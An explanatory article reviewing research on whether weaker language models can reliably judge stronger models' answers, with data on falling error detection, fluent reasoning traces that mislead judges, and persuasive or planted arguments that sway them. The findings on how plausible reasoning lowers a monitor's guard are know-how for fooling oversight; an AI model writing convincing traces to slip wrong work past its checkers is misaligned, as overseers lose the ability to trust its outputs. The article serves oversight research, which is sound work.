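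As the generators improved, the verifiers accepted more of their correct answers but rejected far fewer of their wrong ones. Most true positive rates were above 0.7, and they rose towards 1. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of Llama-3.1-8B's wrong answers but only 17% of Qwen3-32B's. Nearly all the verifiers followed this pattern in all three subjects. It also held in mathematics when the researchers repeated the test with the much larger Qwen3-235B, and when they told Qwen2.5-72B to solve each problem itself before judging.

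### What the verifier lets through

Suppose that 60 of 100 answers are correct and that the verifier accepts 90% of the correct ones, regardless of which model wrote them. These assumed values isolate the effect of the true negative rate.

| Generator | True negative rate | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.68 | 54 | 12.8 | 81% |
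| Qwen3-32B | 0.17 | 54 | 33.2 | 62% |

By the formula for accepted answers, filtering adds 21 points for the weaker generator and 2 for the stronger one.

Qwen2.5-72B is worse at telling right answers from wrong ones when judging Qwen3-32B than when judging Llama, and leniency alone can't explain a fall this large. A more lenient verifier would reject fewer wrong answers, but it would also accept more correct ones. Even if Qwen2.5-72B accepted every correct answer from Qwen3-32B, its balanced accuracy would be only (1 + 0.17) / 2, or 58.5%. On Llama's answers, it would reach 69% with a true positive rate of only 0.7.

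The table assumes the same accuracy for every generator, although stronger generators are right more often. If Qwen3-32B answered 90 of 100 questions correctly and the Llama model answered 60, the verifier would accept about 8 wrong answers from Qwen and 13 from Llama. Someone using the accepted answers would still be better off with Qwen. But the verifier would catch fewer than 2 of Qwen's errors, compared with 27 of Llama's, so the low number of accepted errors from Qwen would be due almost entirely to its own accuracy.

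The figure of 17% may be somewhat too low. Both models belong to the Qwen family and could share blind spots, and Zhou and colleagues cite other work in which checking across families was particularly effective. Shared blind spots can't explain the general trend, though, because it also appears with verifiers from other families. Mistakes in the answer keys could also lower the figure, since they make right answers look wrong and account for a larger share of a strong model's supposed errors than of a weak model's. The researchers rechecked answers with several programs and two language models, which should catch correct answers marked wrong for their format but not errors in the keys.

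### Coherent mistakes

One of the problems is to find the probability that two people, each choosing at random from the first six primes, pick numbers with an even sum. The sum is even if both choose 2 (1 chance in 36) or both choose an odd prime (25 in 36), so the answer is 26/36, or 13/18.

Llama-3.1-8B listed the cases correctly, but then added up all of them, including one it had just said gives an odd sum, and concluded that the sum is always even. Qwen2.5-72B noticed the contradiction, worked out 13/18 and rejected the answer. On the same problem, GPT-4o overlooked the case where both people choose 2, then reasoned correctly from there to 25/36. Qwen2.5-72B called this solution logically sound and accepted it.

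The verifier could solve the problem, but when it read GPT-4o's solution, it accepted the argument without solving the problem again. A reader could find Llama's mistake from the solution alone, because two of its statements contradicted each other. GPT-4o's solution had no such contradiction, so the only way to find the mistake was to list the cases from scratch.

To see whether this example was typical, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini search 98,782 wrong answers for surface errors, which they defined as contradictions, basic slips in arithmetic or factual knowledge, and missing final answers. These errors became less frequent as the generators got stronger. GPT-4.1-mini will have mislabeled some answers, but the trend is consistent with the fall in the true negative rate.

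GPT-4o left the tip out of the $53 grocery bill, and omissions like this are generally hard to spot. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) planted three kinds of flaw in chains of reasoning: missing premises, contradictions and fabricated claims. Missing premises were the hardest for every model and for human readers to detect.

### Correct answers that verifiers reject

In all three subjects, verifiers rejected correct answers more often as problems got harder, which lowered the true positive rate. The true negative rate, the share of wrong answers they rejected, showed no clear trend with difficulty. Case studies suggested that verifiers reject correct answers because they often solve the problem themselves and compare the results, and their own solution is sometimes wrong.

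In one case, GPT-4o, acting as verifier, rejected a correct solution from a 3-billion-parameter model. Alice and Bob each start with a bag of five balls, one in each of the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, and Bob then moves a random ball back. The task is to find the probability that the bags end up matching. They match if Bob returns either of the two balls that share a colour, out of the six in his bag, so the probability is 2/6, or 1/3. GPT-4o agreed that two of the six balls were favourable, but then declared that the right answer was 1/5.

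GPT-4.1-mini then checked a large sample of GPT-4o's verdicts for such mistakes. On hard problems, 39.1% of the false rejections contained a mistake in the verifier's own solution. These mistakes are therefore a major cause of false rejections, but the other rejections must have another cause or contain a mistake that the labelling missed.

Solving and comparing can even make a judge worse than a coin toss. Take a multiple-choice question with k options. Suppose the verifier finds the right option with probability s, otherwise picks a wrong one at random, and accepts only answers that match its own. Then

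TPR = s

TNR = s + (1 − s)(k − 2)/(k − 1)

Zhou and colleagues found balanced accuracy below 50% on the hardest language problems. Their explanation is that some of these problems have three options. On such problems, a verifier that is always wrong has a true positive rate of 0 and a true negative rate of 50%, so its balanced accuracy is 25%.

The formula also helps interpret the collapse in mathematics. When answers are open-ended, k is in effect very large, so two independent wrong answers rarely match. A verifier that solved each problem itself and compared answers would reject almost every wrong one, however strong the generator. A rejection rate of 17% therefore means that Qwen2.5-72B usually either made the same mistake as Qwen3-32B or never made an independent attempt. Telling it to solve the problem first didn't remove the trend, which suggests that the models shared mistakes, or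 that the verifier's attempts weren't independent because the other solution was already in the prompt.

### When a larger verifier is worth paying for

Averaged over all problems, verifiers that solve more problems also judge better, but Zhou and colleagues found that this relationship changes with problem difficulty.

| Problems | Average share solved | What more solving ability brings |
|---|---|---|
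| Hard | 10–30% | little; in mathematics, balanced accuracy levels off at about 0.65 |
| Medium | 40–50% | a steady improvement, with a correlation above 0.9 |
| Easy | 80–90% | a steady improvement at first, then large gains once a verifier solves about 90% |

On hard mathematics problems, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, yet both had a balanced accuracy of around 0.7 as verifiers. The researchers suggest that even the best of these verifiers was too weak at solving such problems to judge solutions to them reliably. On the easiest problems, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly everything, but their balanced accuracy still differed by about 0.1, so a model that can solve a problem may still miss errors in another model's solution.

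A small verifier can match a large one in conditions where neither helps much. Zhou and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-7B with GPT-4o by how much each raised the share of correct answers. The gap between them narrowed on the easiest and hardest problems and with strong generators, but in those conditions neither verifier raised the share by more than 10 points. Easy problems leave few errors to remove, both verifiers do poorly on hard ones, and both often miss a strong generator's errors. On language reasoning with the strongest generator, Qwen2.5-7B rejected more wrong answers than GPT-4o, though both rejected fewer than half.

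Elsewhere GPT-4o had a clear advantage. An operator can tell which case applies by testing both verifiers on sample problems with known answers. Zhou and colleagues did this and chose the small verifier wherever the difference in balanced accuracy was slight. On new problems, this choice reduced accuracy only slightly. But a slight difference may mean that both verifiers are poor, so the operator also needs to check the scores themselves.

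A verifier helps weak and mid-strength generators most. On fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-9B trailed Gemma2-27B by 10.3 points, but by only 2.5 after GPT-4o filtered both models' answers. Across whole subjects, filtering usually closed 30% to 50% of the gap between a weaker and a stronger generator. This is useful for getting inexpensive answers, but the strong model is checking the weak one, which is the reverse of what oversight requires.

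### Verifiers trained to reason

The 15 verifiers were ordinary models prompted to write an explanation. In an appendix, Zhou and colleagues repeated the tests with Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B in thinking mode. Both got better at rejecting wrong answers as problems became easier, which the ordinary verifiers had not done consistently. Longer reasoning therefore helped here, even in the 8B model, which is small enough to be inexpensive to run as a judge.

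Both thinking verifiers still rejected fewer wrong answers as the generators got stronger. The paper describes its chart for them as fading from red (high) to white, while the chart for ordinary verifiers goes from red to blue (low). If the colour scales match, thinking makes the fall less steep.

### Does a judge have to be able to solve the problem?

If judging an answer depends on being able to solve the question, a weak model is at a disadvantage when judging a stronger one. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested this with questions in mathematics, reasoning, business and finance. People graded 1,200 answers from six models. Five of those models then graded the same answers, reasoning first and taking a majority vote over five attempts. The table shows how well their grades agreed with the human grades, measured by Cohen's kappa, when they graded one answer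 at a time.

| Judge | Questions it could answer | Questions it couldn't | Those it couldn't, with a human-written answer to compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.62 | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| Phi-4 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.57 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.55 |

Four of the five judges did much worse on questions they had got wrong themselves, mainly because they didn't know the right answer. When they were given it, they agreed with people far better on the same questions (last column). Those questions were probably harder in other ways too, but this improvement makes it less likely that long or confusing answers caused the drop.

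Krumdick and colleagues infer that a weak judge's verdicts get less reliable as the capability gap grows. They also report that a 7B judge given human-written reference answers can do better than GPT-4o using reference answers it wrote itself. The 7B judge scored higher when grading one answer at a time (0.63 against 0.52) but lower when comparing two (0.56 against 0.64).

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports larger correlations between how accurately models solve problems and how accurately they judge answers. In the study, 11 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters solved problems, then compared their own answers with those of seven other models. The study measured judging accuracy only on pairs with exactly one right answer. The correlation was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.71 for factual questions and 0.90 in programming.

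However, their design inflates the link. A judge that always chose its own answer would be right whenever it had solved the problem and the other model hadn't, so better solvers would automatically look like better judges. Qwen2.5-72B came close to this in mathematics, where it chose its own answer in 86% of the cases in which that answer was wrong and the other model's was right. These judges gave their verdicts without reasoning. When Chen and colleagues let judges reason first, the judges favoured their own wrong answers less often, and models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 did so least often. Those models were also trained differently, so their further improvement isn't purely an effect of longer reasoning.

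The opposing view is that a judge can be weaker than the model it checks, because checking is easier than solving. This is true for some problems. For example, a solution to a convex optimisation problem can come with a dual certificate, a second set of numbers that proves no better solution exists, so the checker only has to do some arithmetic. Computer scientists also believe, though nobody has proved it, that many problems have solutions that are quick to check but slow to find.

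Each view fits one of the two solutions to the prime-number problem. A reader could reject Llama's solution without knowing the answer, because it contradicts itself. To reject GPT-4o's, the reader has to check that the list of cases is complete, which amounts to solving the problem. Weak generators leave errors that a judge can find by reading, so checking is easier than solving. As generators improve, those errors become rarer, and judging the rest takes about as much ability as solving. A dual certificate keeps checking easy because it proves that nothing is missing, but an ordinary written solution includes no such proof.

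### Recognising a fact

Checking an answer can also be easier than producing it when there is nothing to calculate. Someone who can't recall a country's capital may still recognise its name. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) distinguishes this advantage from the kind that relies on a procedure. The researchers taught eight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters 150 invented facts, for instance that something called Hoibalbali cures a made-up disease. The training text contained only plain statements of each fact. Across the board, the models could confirm a fact and reject a false version of it before they could state it.

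A small judge can therefore check some facts it couldn't have produced, but this depends on its training data, and reasoning adds little. Davidson and colleagues also tested large commercial models on share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers. For games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 gave the correct score half the time, accepted a correct score 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. More reasoning effort didn't meaningfully improve verification overall. It made OpenAI's models more likely to accept both true and false statements, but reduced the bias toward acceptance in Google's Gemini models.

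Two of their other findings point to problems for small judges. Smaller models distilled from larger ones kept the ability to accept true statements better than the ability to reject false ones, which is the ability an overseer needs most. When the researchers taught a model an updated fact, it often kept confirming the old version as well as the new one, so as a judge it would approve both an outdated answer and its correction.

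Reasoning can't give a small judge a fact it never learned, and a strong generator's factual errors are likely to be plausible. Davidson and colleagues note that a model can reject "Banana" as the capital of France far more easily than "London".

### Newer generators

The strongest generators that Zhou and colleagues tested, such as GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B without thinking mode, are much weaker than the best models of late 2026, so the trend they found doesn't give a true negative rate for those models. Newer tests cover parts of the question.

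*HALLMARK* (2026) tested how well three language models could find false references in bibliographies. The models caught between 66% and 73% of those GPT-5.1 had written by mistake, compared with at least 92% of those designed to deceive a checker.

In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026), small open models missed errors in proofs more often than frontier models did, by an average of 13 percentage points, but raised false alarms about equally often. Stricter prompts reduced the number of missed errors, in one case almost to zero. Some of that reduction may not reflect better detection, because a verifier that calls every proof wrong also misses no errors. With the strictest prompt, 108 of 140 errors were correctly identified. The paper concludes that small models can find the errors reliably if several prompts make them look for errors in different ways.

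Some verifiers lean towards acceptance and others towards rejection. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review, cites a language model that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers on a mathematics test and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. It also cites a 7B scoring model that accepted only 2% of wrong answers but rejected 39% of correct ones. The wrong answers in the second test were deliberately corrupted, so they may have been easier to spot than a strong model's own mistakes.

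The lean also reverses, toward rejecting work, when models write a program to do the checking. *VerifierBench* (2026) asked 19 models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, for programs that check the work of AI agents. The programs rejected 79% to 96% of invalid work, depending on the model, but accepted only 21% to 70% of valid work. A program applies its tests no matter how convincing the agent's account is, which may be why it is harder to fool. But it also rejects valid work that its writer didn't foresee. Most of the models were large, so the result is weak evidence of what a small judge could write.

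Running a cheap judge many times won't necessarily make up for a low true negative rate. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) assumes that the chance of accepting a wrong answer varies from answer to answer. Suppose a judge accepts 83% of wrong answers, as Qwen2.5-72B did with Qwen3-32B's, and an answer has to pass ten checks. If every wrong answer had the same 83% chance each time, only 0.83¹⁰, or about 16%, would pass all ten. But the judge would also average 83% if it always accepted 80 out of 100 wrong answers and had a 15% chance of accepting each of the other 20. Ten checks would then remove practically all of those 20, but the 80 would still pass.

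## What happens when a weak judge reads the other model's reasoning

Zhou and colleagues always gave their verifiers a full solution to read, so their results don't show whether a judge would catch more errors if it saw only the final answer. A full solution gives the judge more to check, but also an argument for accepting the answer.

*How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) directly tested how seeing a generator's reasoning trace affects a judge. Generators answered 500 questions from each of four datasets. Natural Questions asks for single facts, HotpotQA requires combining several facts, and GSM8K and MATH contain mathematics problems. Ten judges, from 8-billion-parameter models to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, assessed the answers with and without the traces. Without writing any reasoning of their own, they had to reply "certain"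 if they were sure an answer was correct and "uncertain" if not, so a rejection can mean doubt as well as disagreement.

The researchers call GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Claude strong judges and the other seven weak, although some of the weak judges have 32 or 70 billion parameters.

### Single facts

The paper reports mistakes as shares of all answers. "Overconfidence" is the share of all answers that were wrong and that the judge accepted, and "conservativeness" is the share that were correct and that it rejected. If p is the share of correct answers, the usual rates are

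TNR = 1 − overconfidence / (1 − p)

TPR = 1 − conservativeness / p

Qwen3-8B answered 23.2% of the questions correctly on Natural Questions. When it judged these answers without their reasoning traces, its overconfidence (the share of all answers that were wrong but accepted) was 38.2%, and its conservativeness (the share that were right but rejected) was 3.6%. It therefore rejected 50% of the wrong answers (1 − 38.2/76.8) and accepted 84% of the right ones (1 − 3.6/23.2). With the traces, overconfidence rose to 65.8% and conservativeness fell to 1.0%, so it rejected 14% of the wrong answers and accepted 96% of the right ones. Balanced accuracy, the average of these two rates, fell from 67% to 55%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

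The table shows the converted percentages for eight of the judges, first without the trace and then with it.

| Judge | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers accepted | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50 → 14 | 84 → 96 | 67 → 55 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23 → 8 | 90 → 97 | 56 → 52 |
| Qwen3-14B | 50 → 19 | 84 → 94 | 67 → 56 |
| Qwen3-32B | 25 → 20 | 95 → 94 | 60 → 57 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 42 → 26 | 94 → 94 | 68 → 60 |
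| GPT-4o | 70 → 71 | 89 → 83 | 79 → 77 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 55 → 77 | 91 → 75 | 73 → 76 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71 → 92 | 91 → 56 | 81 → 74 |

All seven weak judges accepted more wrong answers when they could read the generator's reasoning trace, and their balanced accuracy fell. With the trace, Qwen3-8B accepted about 88% of the wrong answers it had rejected without it. One question asked who the girl in Green Day's "21 Guns" is. In its trace, the generator put the song on the wrong album, then made up a consistent story about a woman unconnected to the song. A judge that doesn't know the right name can find little in such a story to show that the answer is wrong.

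In the paper, Claude's verdicts agreed with the answer key 84.0% of the time with the trace and 75.8% without it. Most of the answers it judged were wrong, so a judge can raise its agreement just by rejecting more answers. With the trace, Claude rejected 44% of the correct answers. This may still suit someone who needs reliable answers and can accept losing some correct ones, because 69% of the answers Claude accepted were correct, compared with 49% without the trace.

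The size of the effect on weak judges is less certain than the table suggests. In another experiment on Natural Questions, where 36.6% of the answers were correct, the share of wrong answers that Qwen3-8B rejected fell only from 58% to 51%, and its balanced accuracy rose slightly. The paper doesn't explain why the results differ. That experiment tested whether models favour their own reasoning. Qwen3-8B accepted almost the same share of its own answers when it judged them immediately after writing them (61.4%) as when it read them as an outside judge (61.7%).

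### Misleading gains on easy mathematics

On GSM8K, Qwen3-8B accepted almost every answer when it could read the trace. Without the trace, it had wrongly rejected more than a fifth of all the answers. With the trace, it almost stopped doing so, which raised its agreement with the answer key from 75.2% to 94.6%. But it also rejected only 4 of the 30 wrong answers, down from 18 without the trace. A judge that accepted every answer would have scored 94.0%, because that share of the answers was correct.

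Tu and colleagues also built a set of 70 correct and 70 wrong answers to MATH problems, again from Qwen3-8B. Because the set has equal numbers of each, plain agreement and balanced accuracy are the same.

| Judge | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers accepted | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 47 → 16 | 89 → 100 | 68 → 58 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26 → 30 | 80 → 97 | 53 → 64 |
| Qwen3-14B | 66 → 13 | 94 → 100 | 80 → 56 |
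| GPT-4o | 99 → 91 | 93 → 89 | 96 → 90 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 17 → 13 | 100 → 100 | 59 → 56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 → 46 | 97 → 79 | 64 → 62 |

Once they saw the traces, the two Qwen judges accepted every correct answer and nearly every wrong one. Llama was the exception. The trace improved its balanced accuracy by 11 points, mainly because Llama rejected fewer correct answers. It rejected only three more of the 70 wrong answers, a difference that could easily be chance.

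The division into strong and weak judges doesn't fit the mathematics results well. The researchers based it partly on how many factual questions each model could answer, but when judging mathematics with the trace, DeepSeek-V3.1 did no better than the two small Qwen models. None of the judges could work through a problem before answering, which probably hurts their accuracy more in mathematics than on factual questions.

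### Traces from a stronger model

Qwen3-8B is no stronger than most of the judges, so its answers are a poor test of oversight. The experiments that use DeepSeek-V3.1 as the generator are a better test. DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 46.4% of the Natural Questions sample correctly, and six models judged its answers.

| Judge | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers accepted | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
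| Qwen3-8B | 77 → 9 | 74 → 98 | 76 → 54 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66 → 2 | 92 → 99 | 79 → 51 |
| Qwen3-14B | 70 → 7 | 82 → 98 | 76 → 52 |
| GPT-4o | 83 → 13 | 94 → 97 | 88 → 55 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 82 → 6 | 78 → 98 | 80 → 52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88 → 37 | 92 → 78 | 90 → 57 |

Every judge accepted far more answers with the trace, and none stayed much better than chance. GPT-4o had been unaffected by Qwen3-8B's traces and had lost 6 or 7 points on wrong answers from Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, but it lost 70 points with DeepSeek's traces.

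Without the trace, all six judges rejected a larger share of DeepSeek's wrong answers than of Qwen3-8B's. So on these questions, the stronger model's mistakes were hard to catch only when the judge read the reasoning behind them. This may partly explain why error detection falls with stronger generators, since the verifiers in that research always read the solution. But the comparison between the two generators is rough, because they failed on different questions and their answers may have differed in form.

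Hiding the trace would have made a small judge much more useful for checking short factual answers. When Qwen3-8B judged DeepSeek's answers without the trace, 74% of those it accepted were correct, 27 points more than with no filtering. When it saw the trace, 48% were correct, a gain of 2 points.

Tu and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek's traces look plausible and well organised even when the answer is wrong, but they didn't test this. A drop of this size in every judge needs replication, preferably with several strong generators. On GSM8K, DeepSeek's traces again raised every judge's agreement with the answer key but made wrong answers harder to catch. GPT-4o's agreement rose from 66.4% to 95.0%, but it accepted 16 of the 22 wrong answers with the trace and only 5 without it.

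### A lower bar for every answer

Reading a trace could make a judge more willing to accept any answer, or worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separated these effects in 14 models that read images as well as text, the smallest with 2 billion parameters. The judges assessed answers to questions about medical images, charts and pictures that tend to mislead models. GPT-5.4 mini, an OpenAI model, wrote 96 wrong answers and 84 correct ones, each with a chain of thought. The answer stayed the same whether or not the judge saw an explanation.

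The researchers used two measures from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people detect faint signals. In terms of the rates used here, they are

d′ = z(TPR) + z(TNR)

c = ½ [z(TNR) − z(TPR)]

Here z(x) is the point on a standard normal distribution with a share x of the distribution below it, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A judge with a higher d′ is better at separating correct answers from wrong ones, and a judge with a lower c accepts answers more readily.

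When the judges saw the chain of thought, their average rejection rate fell from 42.4% to 28.6% for wrong answers and from 23.3% to 11.7% for correct ones. On average, they became more willing to accept answers (c fell by 0.45), while their ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones (d′) didn't clearly change. Small open models changed a lot. For example, Qwen3-VL-8B's rejection rate for wrong answers fell from 41% to 13%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro hardly changed.

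A judge that has become more lenient is easier to correct than one that has become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, because an operator can demand more confidence before accepting an answer. But this doesn't catch wrong answers that the judge accepts with full confidence. Cai and colleagues' judges chose among four verdicts, from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct". Plausible explanations moved 23% of the wrong answers that a judge had called definitely incorrect to definitely correct.

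DeepSeek's traces made GPT-4o not only more willing to accept answers but also worse at telling correct ones from incorrect ones. By the same formula, GPT-4o's d′ on Natural Questions fell from 2.5 to 0.7 when it read the traces. Adjusting the threshold afterwards cannot restore that lost ability. Several differences between the two experiments could explain this. Cai and colleagues' judges had the image as independent evidence, whereas GPT-4o had only its memory to check the trace against. DeepSeek's wrong traces may also have been more convincing than those of GPT-5.4 mini.

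### Fluency, truth and position

To find out what in a reasoning trace persuades a judge, Tu and colleagues inserted sentences into Qwen3-8B's traces. They first added a few true but irrelevant statements, such as that the Earth orbits the Sun once every 365 days, which broke the flow of the reasoning without adding anything false. They then made the statements false one at a time, for example by changing the orbit to 100 days, to test whether falsehood also mattered.

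The table shows the percentage of answers each judge accepted. Only 44.8% of the answers were correct.

| Judge | Answer alone | Original trace | True statements at the start | True statements at the end | False statements at the start | False statements at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 63.0 | 91.0 | 61.0 | 86.0 | 47.6 | 76.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 62.8 | 87.4 | 58.0 | 81.6 | 53.2 | 67.8 |
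| Qwen3-32B | 79.4 | 85.0 | 74.8 | 88.8 | 71.6 | 81.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.8 | 97.2 | 92.8 | 95.4 | 95.2 | 95.6 |
| GPT-4o | 50.6 | 48.6 | 18.4 | 39.2 | 23.4 | 36.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.2 | 24.4 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 0.0 | 10.0 |

Adding true but irrelevant statements to the start of the reasoning trace cancelled the trace's whole effect on Qwen3-8B. Llama hardly changed its verdicts in any condition. The strong judges changed theirs most, but they weren't judging better. GPT-4o accepted 18.4% of the answers when 44.8% were correct, so it must have rejected at least 59% of the correct ones. DeepSeek must have rejected at least 45% of the correct answers with the original trace, and at least about 98% when the trace included harmless remarks about astronomy, geography and the human body.

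False statements usually lowered acceptance more than true ones, but adding more false statements didn't consistently lower it further. As the statements became false one by one, GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell from 18.4% to 13.4%, 8.6% and 7.8%, then rose to 23.4%. The appendix may explain part of this, because the version labelled "all wrong" contains three errors as printed, while the version before it contains four.

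Position had a clearer effect. True statements at the start of a trace lowered Qwen3-8B's acceptance rate by 30 points, while those at the end lowered it by only 5. Tu and colleagues think that an early fault makes a reader distrust everything after it, while a late one leaves the earlier steps intact. This is awkward for an overseer, since a strong model's trace can begin well and go wrong near the end.

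The researchers conclude that fluency is a key factor in misleading judges. Their experiment supports a weaker claim, that most judges reject more answers when the reasoning has a visible break. The planted sentences were fluent but disrupted the reasoning's connection to the question. The paper also gives only overall acceptance rates for this test, so it doesn't show whether the judges got better at rejecting wrong answers or just rejected more answers, right or wrong.

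In control tests by Cai and colleagues, judges became slightly less willing to accept an answer when it came with a fluent but empty explanation that could have gone with any answer. All 14 judges became much less willing when the attached trace came from a different question. To win acceptance, then, the text had to support the particular answer, not just read fluently. Cai and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 mini argue for each answer with 41 persuasion techniques, including threats, and on average these arguments worked about as well as a plain justification.

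### When the judge has evidence as well

A judge that can look up the facts should depend less on the trace. Zhang and Wu (2026), in *What Do Rationales Communicate?*, gave a verifier the retrieved documents and a proposed answer to each of 400 questions that required several facts. They changed only the trace. The verifier was DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and the service they used doesn't disclose its size.

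The original traces made little difference. On one dataset, MuSiQue, the verifier called 86.5% of answers supported without the trace and 85.5% with it. This verifier had evidence to read, and its acceptance rate did not jump as it did in Tu and colleagues' study. But it was lenient with or without the trace, since only about half of the answers exactly matched the answer key. Some of the gap between the acceptance and match rates comes from strict matching, which marks correct answers wrong when their wording differs.

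Corrupted traces had a much larger effect. When Zhang and Wu swapped a name or date in the trace, or made it point to a different answer, the verifier changed its verdict on 34% to 55% of the questions. This fell to between 10% and 22% when the prompt didn't ask the verifier to check the trace. Most verdicts that changed went from supported to unsupported, even though the answer and the evidence were the same.

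Some of these rejections came from combining two questions in one verdict. On 100 HotpotQA questions, the researchers asked the verifier separately whether the evidence supported the answer, whether the trace was faithful to the evidence, and whether the whole output was acceptable. When a name or date was swapped, the verifier still found the answer supported in 90% of cases but accepted the whole output in only 12%. Asking about the answer and the trace separately could keep an operator from discarding correct answers because of faults in their explanations.

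The verifier also missed corruptions. Two annotators checked a sample chosen to include difficult cases. An annotator who didn't know the verifier's verdicts rejected or marked as unclear nine of ten answers with corrupted traces that the verifier had accepted.

### Judges that reason about the trace

Tu and colleagues didn't let their judges reason, to save computing. Writing out its own reasoning might protect a judge by helping it notice, for example, that the song in the Green Day example is on another album. It might also lead the judge to repeat the trace's argument in its own words, much as GPT-4 repeated mistakes from the answers it was grading in the early experiment by Zheng and colleagues.

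Zhang and Wu ran a small check with a reasoning verifier from the DeepSeek-R1 family. The verifier largely ignored the other model's reasoning trace, whether sound or corrupted, and relied on the documents. This would protect a judge from a misleading argument, but it also means the trace adds length without adding information. But the verifier isn't a small model, and it had access to the evidence.

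Other experiments gave the judge made-up reasoning instead of the generator's own trace. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Evaluating Fake Reasoning Bias in Language Models*, had 17 models choose between two answers after reading an invented argument for the wrong one. Reasoning models resisted these arguments better than ordinary models on factual questions but worse on questions of human preference. One line claiming that most experts agreed with the wrong answer misled models more than an argument with several steps. Even putting the words "let me think" before the wrong answer changed some verdicts, and such cues swayed reasoning models more often than ordinary ones, including at 7 billion parameters. The researchers also saw the invented argument reappear in reasoning models' traces as if it were the models' own thinking.

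An earlier experiment suggests why factual questions differ. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2025) added a false appeal to authority in favour of a wrong option. In mathematics, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell only from 94% to 91%, while that of DeepSeek-V3, its non-reasoning counterpart, fell from 60% to 33%. In history, both lost about 17 or 18 points. R1 could solve the mathematics problems itself, but it couldn't work out the history answers that way. A reasoning trace wasn't enough by itself to prevent the loss of accuracy, since a 70-billion-parameter Llama distilled from R1 lost 19 points in mathematics, more than the ordinary Llama did.

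Results on finding errors in long traces have improved since the first tests. *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (2025) found that judges then located few errors in such traces and that OpenAI's o1-mini and o1-preview did no better than ordinary models. *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2026) reports that reasoning models judge both whole answers and single steps better the longer they reason. Neither result compares the same judge with and without the trace, so neither shows whether longer reasoning by the judge offsets the influence of a convincing trace.

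Cai and colleagues tried making the judge solve the question first and using prompts that warned it to be careful. They found that these defences gave limited protection, which varied from model to model.

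## Whether strong models write reasoning that weak models can use

Reading a strong model's reasoning often makes a weak judge more willing to accept wrong answers. But the reasoning could also help the judge if it includes steps the judge couldn't have worked out alone. Whether it helps depends partly on its legibility, meaning how easily a weaker reader can follow and use it.

In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) measured legibility by having weak models finish reasoning that stronger models had started. They collected about 84,000 reasoning traces from 12 open models on three tests: competition math problems (MATH), graduate-level science questions (GPQA), and logic puzzles from the US law school admission test (LSAT). The weak models were Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, and Meta's Llama-3.2-1B. Neither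 had been explicitly trained to write out reasoning.

### Finishing another model's reasoning

The researchers took traces that had led to a right answer and split each into sentences. They gave the weak model the question and the first three sentences, as if it had written them itself, and let it continue to an answer. They repeated this with six sentences, nine, and so on until the weak model had the whole trace.

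First-order transfer utility is the weak model's mean accuracy over all these lengths. Suppose a weak model gets the first fifth of a trace, then two fifths, and so on, and its accuracy at the five points is 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. Then

first-order transfer utility = (0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 + 0.8 + 0.9) / 5 = 0.54

Another trace might leave the weak model's accuracy at 0.2 until the last fifth and then raise it to 0.9. Both traces end at the same accuracy, but the second has a first-order transfer utility of only 0.34 because most of it doesn't help the weak model.

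Second-order transfer utility measures whether the gains come evenly or all at once. For each problem that the weak model solves at some point, the researchers record how much of the trace it had when it first got the right answer. If h(x) is the share of these first successes at point x, and N is the number of points, then

second-order transfer utility = −Σ h(x) log h(x) / log N

This score equals 1 if first successes are equally common at every point and 0 if they all come at the same point. If the weak model stays correct after its first success, the first invented trace scores 0.95 and the second 0.33.

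The second measure mostly tracks trace length (correlation −0.91), although it is meant to detect traces that reveal the answer immediately or omit the key step until the end. This may be partly because the weak model gets many attempts within the first few per cent of a long trace, so lucky guesses often put its first success there.

### Accuracy and transfer utility

The table lists the 12 models from most to least accurate. Accuracy is averaged over the three tests. The next three columns give first-order transfer utility in per cent, averaged over the two weak models.

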